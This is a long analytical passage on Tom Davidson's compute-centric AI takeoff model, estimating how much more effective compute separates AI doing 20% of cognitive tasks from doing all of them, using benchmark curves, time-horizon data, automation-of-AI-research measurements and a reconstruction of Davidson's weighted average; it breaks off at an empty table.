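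In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most of them worked in agriculture. The methods that did this brought us nowhere near automating the rest. AI might similarly automate 20% of today's tasks with methods that don't lead to automating all of them.

The main counter-argument is that enough general ability could make up for specific weaknesses. For instance, a model that is bad at clicking on the right part of a screen might write a program that does the job without a mouse. Workarounds like this would make the hardest tasks easier to automate, because AI could do them without the skills they usually require.

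This is plausible, but it shortens the gap only when AI gets around a weakness with abilities it already has. If AI invents a better way to train its successors on the hard task, this is faster growth in effective compute in Davidson's model. Takeoff is then shorter because developers cross the same gap faster.

### Eleven kinds of language test

The most detailed comparison of tasks available to Davidson came from language tests. OpenAI had published scores for eight models of different sizes, up to GPT-3, on tests in 11 categories, including translation, trivia, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words. Lukas Finnveden, an AI forecasting researcher, projected these scores to much larger models in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020).

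To compare the categories, Finnveden put them on one scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is the best possible result:

rescaled score = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (best possible accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

The best possible accuracy was partly a guess. Where a human score existed, he assumed that the maximum was about 5% higher.

All eight models had trained on the same amount of text. This was more than was efficient for the small models, so they were unusually good for their size. Finnveden therefore compared scores with each model's loss instead of its size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word. He then used published scaling laws to work out the compute needed to reach any given loss. He fitted the scores with both straight lines and S-shaped curves, which flatten as they approach the maximum.

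Davidson used these graphs to estimate how much more compute AI would need to pass 90% in the last category than in the first. The gap is about 4 OOMs with straight lines and about 5 OOMs with S-curves. Both figures leave out the hardest test, ANLI, which people had written over three rounds to fool language models. GPT-3 had barely begun to beat guessing on it.

Davidson then made several adjustments:

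| Step | Distance between easiest and hardest |
|---|---|
| Finnveden's curves | 4 to 5 OOMs |
| Leave out text completion, which closely resembles GPT-3's training | 4 OOMs |
| Allow for better scaling laws | 3 OOMs |
| Add 2 OOMs for the greater variety of paid work | 5 OOMs |

Leaving out text completion, the easiest of the ten categories the S-curves cover, makes sense for a reason Davidson doesn't give. If each category counts equally, AI can do 20% of them once it has solved the second easiest, so the gap should start there.

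The scaling correction is also reasonable. Under the Chinchilla rule, which came out after Finnveden's forecast, each OOM of compute reduces loss by more, so a fixed difference in loss between two categories corresponds to fewer OOMs of compute. But Davidson estimated the size of the correction without redoing the curves.

The last 2 OOMs are Davidson's judgement. Test makers choose tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models, so the tests vary less in difficulty than jobs do. Paid work also involves much more than language. On the other hand, test makers often discard questions that a model can already answer. Finnveden warned that continued filtering could leave narrow tests that are unusually hard for AI but have little to do with real work. Davidson is probably right that work varies more in difficulty than these tests, but no data support adding 2 OOMs rather than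 1 or 4.

The reviewer found the benchmark evidence particularly compelling, but thought Davidson should treat the result as a lower bound on the gap instead of a best guess. That seems right for the estimate of 3 OOMs, which comes from a narrow set of tasks, but it doesn't follow for the estimate of 5 OOMs, which Davidson has already adjusted upward to allow for that narrowness.

### How the extrapolation fared

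Finnveden expected near-perfect scores to take at least 3 more OOMs of compute than GPT-3 used, and thought they would more likely than not arrive after 5 or 6. In April 2022, he checked the curves against PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) reports that PaLM's average score was right on trend. But PaLM was two years newer than GPT-3, and its developers claimed to have improved the algorithms. After allowing for that, Finnveden thought the result looked more like a shortfall.

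A similar check of GPT-4 in 2023 could use only four of the more than 20 original tests. GPT-4 did better than the curves predicted on grade-school science questions and worse on two of the others, one of which combined reading with arithmetic. Its average was again close to the trend. By then these tests were nearly too easy to be informative.

These checks support the forecast of average progress, but the gap depends on how far apart the easy and hard tasks are, which a forecast can get badly wrong even if it gets the average right. Back-tests in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* showed the same weakness in forecasts of this kind. Compute predicted combined scores moderately well but individual tasks less well.

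PaLM's results by category hint that the distance between easy and hard tasks was smaller than the curves implied. PaLM scored below the curve on text completion, one of GPT-3's best categories, while making impressive gains on ANLI. If easy tasks progress more slowly than expected and hard ones catch up, fewer OOMs separate them. But this is one model, and Finnveden did not find the ANLI gains especially surprising.

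### StarCraft and month-long lessons

Davidson also compared language models with AI that learns by trial and error. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. OpenAI's first GPT model was almost as large, with 117 million parameters, but took only about 10^19 FLOP. AlphaStar therefore used about 20,000 times as much compute, or a little over 4 OOMs more. Davidson believed that game-playing systems generally need several OOMs more compute than language models of the same size, but he left it to others to check.

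AlphaStar and GPT-1 were similar in size, but AlphaStar played at a high professional level, while GPT-1 could not write well enough to work as a writer. The compute used to train them therefore doesn't show how much it takes to reach a professional standard in each field, which is what height means in the landscape. Developers now also apply trial-and-error learning to models that have already learned a lot from text. Such a model may need far less practice at a new task than a system built for a single game.

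Another estimate uses horizon length, a concept from *Bio Anchors*. It is how much data a model must process before it can tell whether a change improved its performance. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every word or part of a word. A model that runs a business might have to wait weeks to learn whether a decision was good. In *Bio Anchors*, the cost of training is roughly

training compute = compute per second of experience × horizon length × number of lessons

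If two tasks need models of the same size and the same number of lessons, their training compute differs by the same ratio as their horizon lengths. A month is about 2.6 million seconds, so lengthening the horizon from ten seconds to a month multiplies compute by about 260,000, or a little over 5 OOMs. Going from one second to a year would add 7.5 OOMs. Davidson thought the shorter range more realistic and very tentatively concluded that the gap is more than 5 OOMs.

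He gave this estimate little weight because it is debatable whether horizon length is a useful concept. Finnveden was also unsure whether the concept is coherent. Later progress adds to the doubt, because models that learned mostly from text, with a horizon of a fraction of a second, can now do some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Training on longer tasks has helped them, so the horizon may still matter, but skills learned from quick feedback evidently carry over to long tasks to some extent.

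### Which estimates can be added together

The reviewer pointed out that some of these distances might add up. Suppose tasks that require trial-and-error learning span 4 OOMs, as language tasks do, and each also needs 4 OOMs more effective compute than a comparable language task. The hardest of them would then be 8 OOMs above the easiest language task. This affects the gap only if people are paid to do both of those tasks.

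Adding the distances in full assumes that the same task is hardest in every respect. If one source of difficulty varies by 3 OOMs and another by 4, a task at the top of both ranges is 7 OOMs from a task at the bottom of both. But a task at the top of the first range and the bottom of the second is only 1 OOM from a task with the reverse. A real economy has so many tasks that some are probably hard in both ways, but these may account for little of the total pay.

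Some of the estimates also overlap. Davidson attributes part of AlphaStar's extra compute to its longer horizon, so adding the full 4 OOMs from AlphaStar to the 5 from horizon length would count that part twice. The 2 OOMs he added to the language estimate for the variety of paid work also account for some of the extra compute that tasks like these need. Adding the 3 OOMs from language tests to the 4 from AlphaStar is more defensible and gives 7.

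From the differences in difficulty between tasks, Davidson concluded that the gap is more than 3 orders of magnitude, with a best guess of 5, and that 8 is plausible. The figure of 3 has the best support because it starts from test scores. The figures of 5 and 8 depend on how much harder other work is than language tasks, and Davidson had very little data on that.

### Time horizons in different fields

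METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides some of the missing data. It applied METR's time-horizon measure to nine existing benchmarks, most of them outside METR's usual software tasks. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its screen.

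The delay between the fields is more useful for estimating the compute gap than the ratio of their time horizons. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software but were about two years behind. Two years correspond to about 2.2 OOMs if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 3.4 at Epoch AI's higher estimate of 50-fold a year. A hundredfold difference in horizon doesn't imply a gap of 2 OOMs, because horizons measure human working time, not compute.

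This estimate is rough because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, the main test of computer use, and assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in software. The delay may also have a superficial cause. In the OSWorld paper, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which better tools might fix without much more training. But models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying code instead of looking at a picture of it, so inaccurate clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

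Tesla's self-driving software doubled its horizon about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for mathematics contests. It is a separate system that has to run in a car, so we can't use its slow progress to estimate how much extra compute a leading general model would need to drive.

In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. A related model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of nearly five hours on software tasks. Office tasks also differ in how hard they are for AI. As *Where's my ten minute AGI* notes, AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. At the time, though, the best systems completed only a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, which take people a median of about two minutes.

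In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects AI time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The benchmarks leave out most of Moravec's landscape of human abilities, including the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. They also include very few fields in which AI has short horizons. METR therefore could not tell whether the weakest fields will catch up or stay behind, which matters a great deal for how hard the last tasks will be to automate.

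### One factor behind the scores

Studies of how benchmark scores vary seem at first to support a single scale of intelligence. They use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain many scores. Psychologists use it on intelligence tests, where people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others.

AI models show the same pattern:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in scores.
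- *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a single dominant factor in a more recent set of leading models, with 79.4% of the variation.
- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the share at 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

In this last study, scores on a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. That correlation may come from as few as five models, so it is weak evidence that the two skills are separate.

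A strong general factor is compatible with a very large gap. The usual model of test results gives each AI system one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty:

chance of success = *S*(ability − difficulty)

Here *S* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Factor analysis tests whether one ability number per system is enough, but the gap depends on the tasks' difficulty numbers, which can be any distance apart. Suppose scores on proofreading and on running a hospital ward both rise steadily with compute, but the ward always needs 6 OOMs more compute to reach the same score. The models that are best at one task will also be best at the other, so a single factor will explain nearly all the variation in scores even though the tasks are 6 OOMs apart.

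The studies also leave out the hardest work, because if every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and can't be correlated with anything. The March study reports a related limitation, that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing. For tests of economic work, which matter most here, *One Capability or Many?* found that its two ways of checking a benchmark's validity gave conflicting results.

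The general factor does support part of Davidson's picture, because if one number predicts most of what a model can do, AI's progress can reasonably be described as a single rising water level. This description is only approximate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one number per model predicts scores well, but it also cites an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on this component are strong at programming and weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. The heights of tasks therefore seem to depend partly on what each company trains its models to do.

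Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, a problem that also affects IQ scores. We therefore can't calculate the distance between two tasks by subtracting benchmark scores. We have to measure how much effective compute it takes to reach a professional standard in each.

If people and machines shared a single scale, tasks that are harder for people would also be harder for AI, by about the same amount in every field. The effective compute AI needs to reach a professional standard would then differ by only an OOM or so between very different kinds of work. In a rugged landscape, it would differ by several OOMs between some fields, and a task's difficulty for people would be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI.

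In METR's results, a task's difficulty for people predicts its difficulty for AI well in some fields and badly in others. In competitive programming, problems that take people longer are much harder for AI. But on a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no significant relationship to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. In tests of video understanding, video length also made little difference. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. These mixed results and the two-year delay in computer use point to a moderately rugged landscape, at least among the tasks that researchers have measured.

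## Evidence from paid work and the use of AI

Benchmarks cover only a small part of the work people are paid for. The effective-compute gap begins where AI can readily perform 20% of all paid cognitive work. In principle, researchers could observe when AI reaches that point, instead of projecting it from test scores, and look up how much effective compute the leading models had used by then. That would establish the lower end of the gap and leave only the upper end to estimate.

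### What AI at the 20% mark would be worth

Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% mark would be worth about $10 trillion a year, which works out to about $500 billion for each 1% of tasks. This conversion is rough. Many tasks have a physical part that software can't do, which lowers the value, but AI that costs less than a person would do a greater volume of each task than people did, which raises it.

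In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson used these sums to guess where the gap starts. Suppose the best systems of July 2022, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, could already do 1% of tasks. Market estimates suggested that the value of AI was doubling about every two years, and the largest training runs were growing about tenfold in the same time. Going from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, so AI would reach 20% somewhere above 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Davidson did not know how reliable the market estimates were. They also measure what customers spend on AI, which can be very different from what AI can do.

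Suppose an industry pays translators $1 million a year and a new model can do all of their work. The model's ability is then worth $1 million on Davidson's scale. If only a tenth of the customers switch to it, the work it does is worth $100,000. If the model's owner charges 1% of a translator's price, its revenue is $1,000, a thousandth of the value of its ability. AI could therefore pass the 20% mark while AI companies earned far less than $10 trillion.

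Use varies widely even when everyone can buy the same tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's system for delegating work to AI agents. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, but adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven, even though the number of active users had grown more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI, with much the same help that lawyers at other firms could have bought, was generating 13 times as much AI output per month as in November 2025.

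Davidson separates growth in what AI can do from growth in its effect on the world. He trusts forecasts of ability more, because forecasting the effect also requires predicting regulation, shortages of physical equipment and the labor of fitting AI into existing work. But ability is harder to measure, and he concedes that his measures of it are "at some risk of involving made-up concepts derived from a growth model".

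### Tests built from real jobs

To observe the 20% mark directly, researchers would have to sample from all paid cognitive tasks, weight the tasks by pay, and find out which ones AI could do profitably and to a professional standard after a year of adjustment. Existing tests cover parts of this.

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025) has the broadest coverage, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other professionals then compared the models' results with those of human experts, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons.

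About a month later, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) published the *Remote Labor Index*, which tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5% of the projects.

Both results are more than a year old, and METR's time horizons have grown roughly tenfold since, so today's models should score much higher. The contrast between them still shows how much the measured share depends on what counts as a task. GDPval's tasks are self-contained and come with the files they need. A freelance project combines many steps, and the client may reject all of it if one part is bad. An AI that does each step correctly 90% of the time would get everything right in only 12% of 20-step projects.

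Davidson's percentages refer to subtasks so small that AI either completes one or doesn't. By that measure, a system that fails at most projects may still do a large share of the work. But neither test reports results by subtask, and a score of about 50% on GDPval could equally mean that AI can do half of all tasks or that it does every task well half of the time. In the second case, an employer who can't tell the good work from the bad may get little benefit from it.

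The Anthropic Economic Index is based on what people ask AI to do. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymized conversations from November 2025. The answers covered the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how independently Claude worked, whether it succeeded, and whether the conversation was for work, education or personal use. Anthropic points out that the data on success give a better idea of which tasks AI might automate than a record of use alone.

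However, people probably bring Claude work that they expect it to do well, so its success rate on those tasks is likely to be higher than it would be across all paid work. Usage data can also understate Claude's ability, because they leave out tasks that no one has tried to delegate.

### How much AI research AI does

Adoption is less of a problem inside AI companies. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Davidson's reviewer expected the AI industry to be better able and more motivated than almost any other to reorganize its work around AI. AI research is nearly pure cognitive work, much of it is programming, and many of its results are easy to score. The use of AI there should therefore be closer to its capabilities than in other industries.

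OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a measurement in which an AI agent reviews the tasks that researchers have given to coding agents, judges whether each one succeeded, and estimates how long it would have taken a person. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

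A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November and estimated how often agents succeed without any help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

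OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not account for all of the improvement. The percentages also cover only the tasks researchers delegated. If they delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 23% of those tasks unaided. By OpenAI's count in September, agents still did very little high-level planning.

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If the odds of success keep growing as they did from March to October, agents will need 13 to 16 months to get from 25% to 79%. At 12-fold growth in effective compute a year, that is roughly 1.2 to 1.5 OOMs. This suggests that even tasks within one laboratory can be more than an OOM apart, assuming that the trend reflects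 better models and that the two kinds of work improve at the same rate.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic introduced a way to estimate how much of all its AI research is automated, including work that nobody delegates. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its records and internal messages for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. One copy of Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and another rated how automated it was, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

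In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. The index weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), whereas Davidson weights them by pay. This difference probably matters little within one company. It matters more that Claude rated its own contribution, and that a task that needs a supervisor is only partly automated.

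Another approach is to work backward from how much AI speeds up research. In Davidson's model, if AI takes over a share *f* of research tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *f*) and at most the cube of that. A speed-up of *g* therefore implies a share between two limits:

1 − 1/*g*^(1/3) ≤ *f* ≤ 1 − 1/*g*

Two recent findings give values for *g*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. If that trade would leave output unchanged, agents make each remaining person 1/0.6, or about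 1.7, times as productive.

| Evidence | Implied share of AI research tasks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, August 2026 | 26% |
| METR's speed-up of 1.9 times | 19 to 47% |
| OpenAI's survey on headcount | 16 to 40% |

All three pieces of evidence are weak. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, METR's margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, and people may be poor judges of a trade they will never have to make. But the three depend on different data and assumptions, and all are compatible with AI having reached about 20% of AI research.

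That doesn't show that AI has reached the start of Davidson's gap, which is 20% of all cognitive work. AI research is a tiny part of the economy and probably one of the easier parts for AI, since so much of it is programming. If AI can do 26% of it, the share for nursing, management and sales combined may be much lower. The studies above include no comparable measurement for those occupations, so we don't know whether AI has passed 20% overall.

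### When only some of the work gets faster

In programming too, AI can do much more work without a matching increase in finished output. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, people could not review it fast enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and slow progress.

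Anthropic called its problem a textbook example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a project consists of several steps and only some of them get faster, the slow steps limit the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

Here *s* is the share of the work that gets faster and *k* is how many times faster it gets. Suppose coding is a third of the work of producing a piece of software, and AI makes it three times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Each piece of software then takes 22% less time, the same saving as if AI did 22% of the tasks outright, so developers produce only 29% more. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, output would rise by only half.

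In this example, AI removed two thirds of the coding work but only 22% of the work on the whole project. Davidson's definition is closer to measuring the whole project, because it covers all the work people are paid for.

### Why partial automation might come late

Programmers get some benefit from AI that can do only part of their job. Davidson expected this benefit to be hard to get in many jobs, and argued that the difficulty makes the effective-compute gap smaller.

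Preparing a presentation involves learning about the topic, planning, writing, checking for errors and speaking. Suppose AI can write the presentation, but only from a plan in a special format. Producing that plan may take a person as long as writing the presentation. Organizations in this position might make little use of AI until it can do nearly the whole job. If most jobs draw on the same basic abilities, AI may become useful in most of them at about the same time, shortly before it can do them completely.

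Davidson gives a toy case. There are 100 subtasks in the economy, and each job needs 90 of them. AI learns the subtasks one by one in random order. A job gains nothing from AI until AI can do 80 of the 90 subtasks it needs, or 89% of them, so a typical job starts to benefit when AI can do about 89% of all subtasks. If each job needs a random set of 90, the benefits arrive almost all at once:

| Subtasks AI can do, out of 100 | Jobs that benefit |
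|---|---|
| 86 | 3% |
| 87 | 12% |
| 88 | 34% |
| 89 | 71% |
| 90 | 100% |

AI in this economy looks useless for most of its development. It then becomes useful almost everywhere while learning four more subtasks, and can do every job completely once it has learned the last ten.

The effect on the gap can be large. If Davidson's best-guess curve described subtasks, going from 20% to 100% of them would take 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute, but going from 89% to 100% would take only half an order of magnitude. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, developers would achieve that smaller increase in about six months.

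The result depends heavily on the threshold of 80 out of 90. If a job started to benefit when AI could do 45 of its subtasks, the benefits would begin at about 50% of all subtasks, and the remaining distance on the same curve would be 2.3 OOMs. The toy case also doesn't specify how much compute separates one subtask from the next. If the last ten subtasks are far harder than the rest, the distance from the first benefits to full automation could still be several OOMs.

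Experience in AI research is evidence against such a high threshold. Researchers have found ways to use AI that does only part of a task, as OpenAI's count of human interventions and Anthropic's 90% rate of collaboration show. But AI companies may be unusually good at this, and a hospital or a court may find it much harder to divide work between people and machines.

One of Anthropic's numbers does look like the sudden arrival in the toy case. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. At the 12-fold rate, effective compute would have grown by about half an OOM in that time, but on Davidson's curve the same rise should take more than 2 OOMs. Perhaps many tasks needed the same few abilities and so became easy at the same time. But a rating scale can produce the same pattern. If Claude's contribution to many tasks rose gradually from just under half to just over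 half, they would all move from "collaborates" to "leads" within a short time.

Davidson's argument also depends partly on his definition of what AI can "readily perform", which gives organizations only a year to adapt their workflows. He notes that if takeoff lasted many decades, they would have much longer to find uses for partial automation. He sets this aside because his model implies that developers would cross even a large gap in less than 20 years. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because a short takeoff leaves little time to adapt, which makes the gap smaller and so shortens takeoff.

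The reviewer objected that slow adaptation is a delay and that the model should treat it as one. Shrinking the gap changes the length of takeoff in the right direction, but it can misrepresent how takeoff unfolds, especially if AI is improving itself. Suppose each generation of AI halves the time needed to develop the next, starting from a year. Ten generations then take 24 months, and any number of further generations would add almost nothing. If researchers also need three months to put each generation to work, ten generations take 54 months, and every later one adds at least three more. This delay prevents explosive growth, an effect that no choice of gap can reproduce.

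The reviewer thought delays might shrink toward zero as AI approached AGI, which could make the approximation reasonable, but wanted Davidson to state and defend this assumption. The objection seems right, because the compute needed to create an ability and the time organizations take to use it are separate quantities, and combining them makes the gap harder to measure. Removing the adjustment would leave a larger gap than Davidson's other evidence suggests after he has shrunk it.

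### A forecast for the end of 2026

In early 2025, one forecaster updated Davidson's model with newer data and made predictions that we can now begin to check. The forecaster called the years between wake-up and full automation "crunch time" and changed two inputs, raising the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year and recalculating how much compute AGI requires based on what AI could already do.

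For the second change, the forecaster estimated that systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. This was a judgement based on interviews with researchers and tests of research engineering, and the forecaster considered anything from 1 to 10% reasonable. The systems' effective compute was estimated at about 10^27 FLOP, based partly on their prices. Davidson's curve has 2 OOMs between 1% and 20% of tasks and another 4 between 20% and 100%. Applying those distances to the new starting point gives an AGI requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, instead of Davidson's 10^36.

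| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| New starting point only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

In the central scenario, AI would be able to do at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027, with full automation in 2028.

The forecast for 2026 looks about right, and possibly low. Anthropic's index had already reached 26% in August, and the shares implied by METR's speed-up and OpenAI's survey are mostly above 20%. Davidson's original inputs gave a much worse forecast. If effective compute has grown 12-fold a year from 10^27 FLOP, it is now a little over 10^29. On the original curve, AI at that level can do at most 1% of tasks, and with the default inputs AI would not reach 1% of cognitive tasks until about 2029. An estimate of 1% is far too low for AI research, although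 the economy as a whole is harder to judge.

Other predictions in the update fit the evidence less well. It predicted that AI would do a tenth of research tasks by the end of 2025, but Anthropic's index was still below 1% two months later. It also predicted that AI assistance would barely affect the overall pace of progress in 2026 and 2027, but METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving almost twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks.

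The index can also be used to check the method. If it measured the share of tasks AI could do, and the curve had the right shape, the update's calculation would give the same AGI requirement from any starting month. Starting from 1% in February 2026 gives about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, but starting from 26% in August gives about 3 × 10^32, some 60 times less. The share rose much faster than the curve predicts, so either the index exaggerates the change or the lower part of the curve is too flat for AI research.

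The 2026 forecast was roughly right, but this lends little support to a gap of 4 OOMs because the forecast concerned the climb from 2.5% to 20%, which lies below the gap. The forecaster re-estimated where AI stood on Davidson's curve and how fast it was moving, but in the central case kept the distances between points on the curve. The more aggressive scenario cut the distance between 1% and 100% from 6 OOMs to 4.5, partly so that AGI would need less compute without implying an implausibly high share of automation in 2024. The conservative scenario lengthened it to 8 OOMs to allow for a longer tail of difficult tasks. None of these figures came from new measurements of how much harder the last tasks are than the first. The earliest test of the distance above 20% will be whether AI can do half of research tasks by the end of 2027.

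## How the estimates were combined into a factor of 10,000

None of this evidence measures the effective-compute gap directly, and the estimates range from half an OOM to about eight. To arrive at one number, Davidson listed eight considerations in the *Takeoff speeds report* and gave each a weight from 1 to 5:

| Consideration | Davidson's takeaway | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train AGI | Sets a ceiling on the gap | 5 |
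| Abilities of current AI | Limits how low the gap can start | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2, or more if AGI needs a lot of compute |
| Differences between tasks | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Brain size in animals | Best guess 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size in humans | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
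| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Makes the gap smaller | 4 |

Davidson calls these takeaways very tentative. He explains in a footnote that his best guess of 4 orders of magnitude is based partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of this table. He makes this guess before considering how much compute AGI needs.

### Recomputing the average

Five of the rows give a size for the gap. The calculation below is a reconstruction from the printed table, not Davidson's own. It counts "more than 5" as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5:

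(2 × 5 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2.5) ÷ (2 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3) = 58.5 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.2 OOMs

That is close to Davidson's 4. His toy model, in which developers gain one OOM from a larger share of chips and cover the rest at 0.4 OOMs a year, turns the result into years:

years = (gap − 1) ÷ 0.4

The next table, also a reconstruction, repeats the calculation with different inputs.

| What goes into the average | Gap | Years in the toy model |
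|---|---|---|
| All five rows | 4.2 OOMs | 8 |
| All five rows, equally weighted | 4.1 OOMs | 8 |
| Without the two brain rows | 5.0 OOMs | 10 |
| The two brain rows alone | 2.7 OOMs | 4 |
| Without the row on improvement within one kind of task | 4.0 OOMs | 7 |
| All five rows, before most of the allowance for AI's uneven abilities | 2.8 OOMs | 4 |

Davidson's weights make almost no difference. The three rows that don't concern brains all have a best guess or lower limit of 5, so moving weight among them changes nothing. The average depends almost entirely on how much of the total weight goes to brains:

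gap ≈ 5 − 2.3 × (share of the weight on brain evidence)

The brain comparisons get 5 of the 14 points of weight, or 36%. Including them lowers the gap from 5 orders of magnitude to 4.2, which makes it nearly seven times smaller and shortens takeoff by two years. Anyone who thinks these comparisons are worthless should therefore use a factor of about 100,000 instead of 10,000, while someone who trusts only them should use about 500.

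Davidson bounds the estimate in much the same way in the shorter summary of his work. He says a gap well above 5 OOMs seems to conflict with how intelligence changes with brain size in humans and chimpanzees. A gap below 2 seems to him to conflict with how AI has improved as training runs have grown, and with the likelihood that AI will be much better at some tasks than at others. The summary has only three numerical estimates: about 5 OOMs from AI's improvement with training compute, about 2 from brains, and more than 5 from horizon length. Their unweighted average is again 4 OOMs.

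The agreement among the three estimates of five is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the data on differences between tasks and on improvement within one kind of task comes from OpenAI's GPT models. The estimates from horizon length and from differences between tasks also overlap. If one of these estimates is wrong, the others may well be wrong in the same direction.

Two of the 5-OOM estimates and the figure for human brains also include Davidson's upward adjustments for the variety of paid work and AI's uneven abilities. The last row of the table removes these three adjustments, using 3 OOMs for differences between tasks, 2.5 for a single kind of task (midway between Go and language models) and 1 for human brains. The average falls to 2.8, so about a third of the 4.2 OOMs comes from Davidson's allowance for how uneven AI's abilities will be. He is probably right to make some allowance,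 but its size is a matter of judgement.

### A heavy weight without a number

The difficulty of automating part of a job has a weight of 4, the same as the differences between tasks, but no numerical estimate. Davidson says only that it makes the gap somewhat smaller, and perhaps significantly smaller.

If we treat it as a sixth estimate of *x* OOMs, the average becomes

gap = (58.5 + 4*x*) ÷ 18

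If *x* is 1 OOM, the gap is 3.5 OOMs and takeoff lasts about 6 years in the toy model. If *x* is 3.4 OOMs, the gap is exactly 4. Davidson's best guess is therefore compatible with a mild version of this argument, but a strong version would reduce the estimate to well below 4.

This consideration probably doesn't belong in an average, because it is a reason to shrink whatever gap the other evidence suggests rather than an independent estimate of the gap. It would be more natural to subtract something from the result. And if the difficulty is only that organizations take time to adapt, as Davidson's outside reviewer argued, it is a delay and should not change the gap.

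### Averaging lower bounds

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected to averaging the estimates because several of them are only lower bounds. If one survey shows that a lake is at least 10 metres deep and another shows that it is at least 50, the average is 30 metres, which the second survey rules out. The reviewer thought Davidson should, roughly speaking, take the largest lower bound instead.

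The result depends on which figures we accept as bounds:

| Figures used | Size of the gap | Years in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
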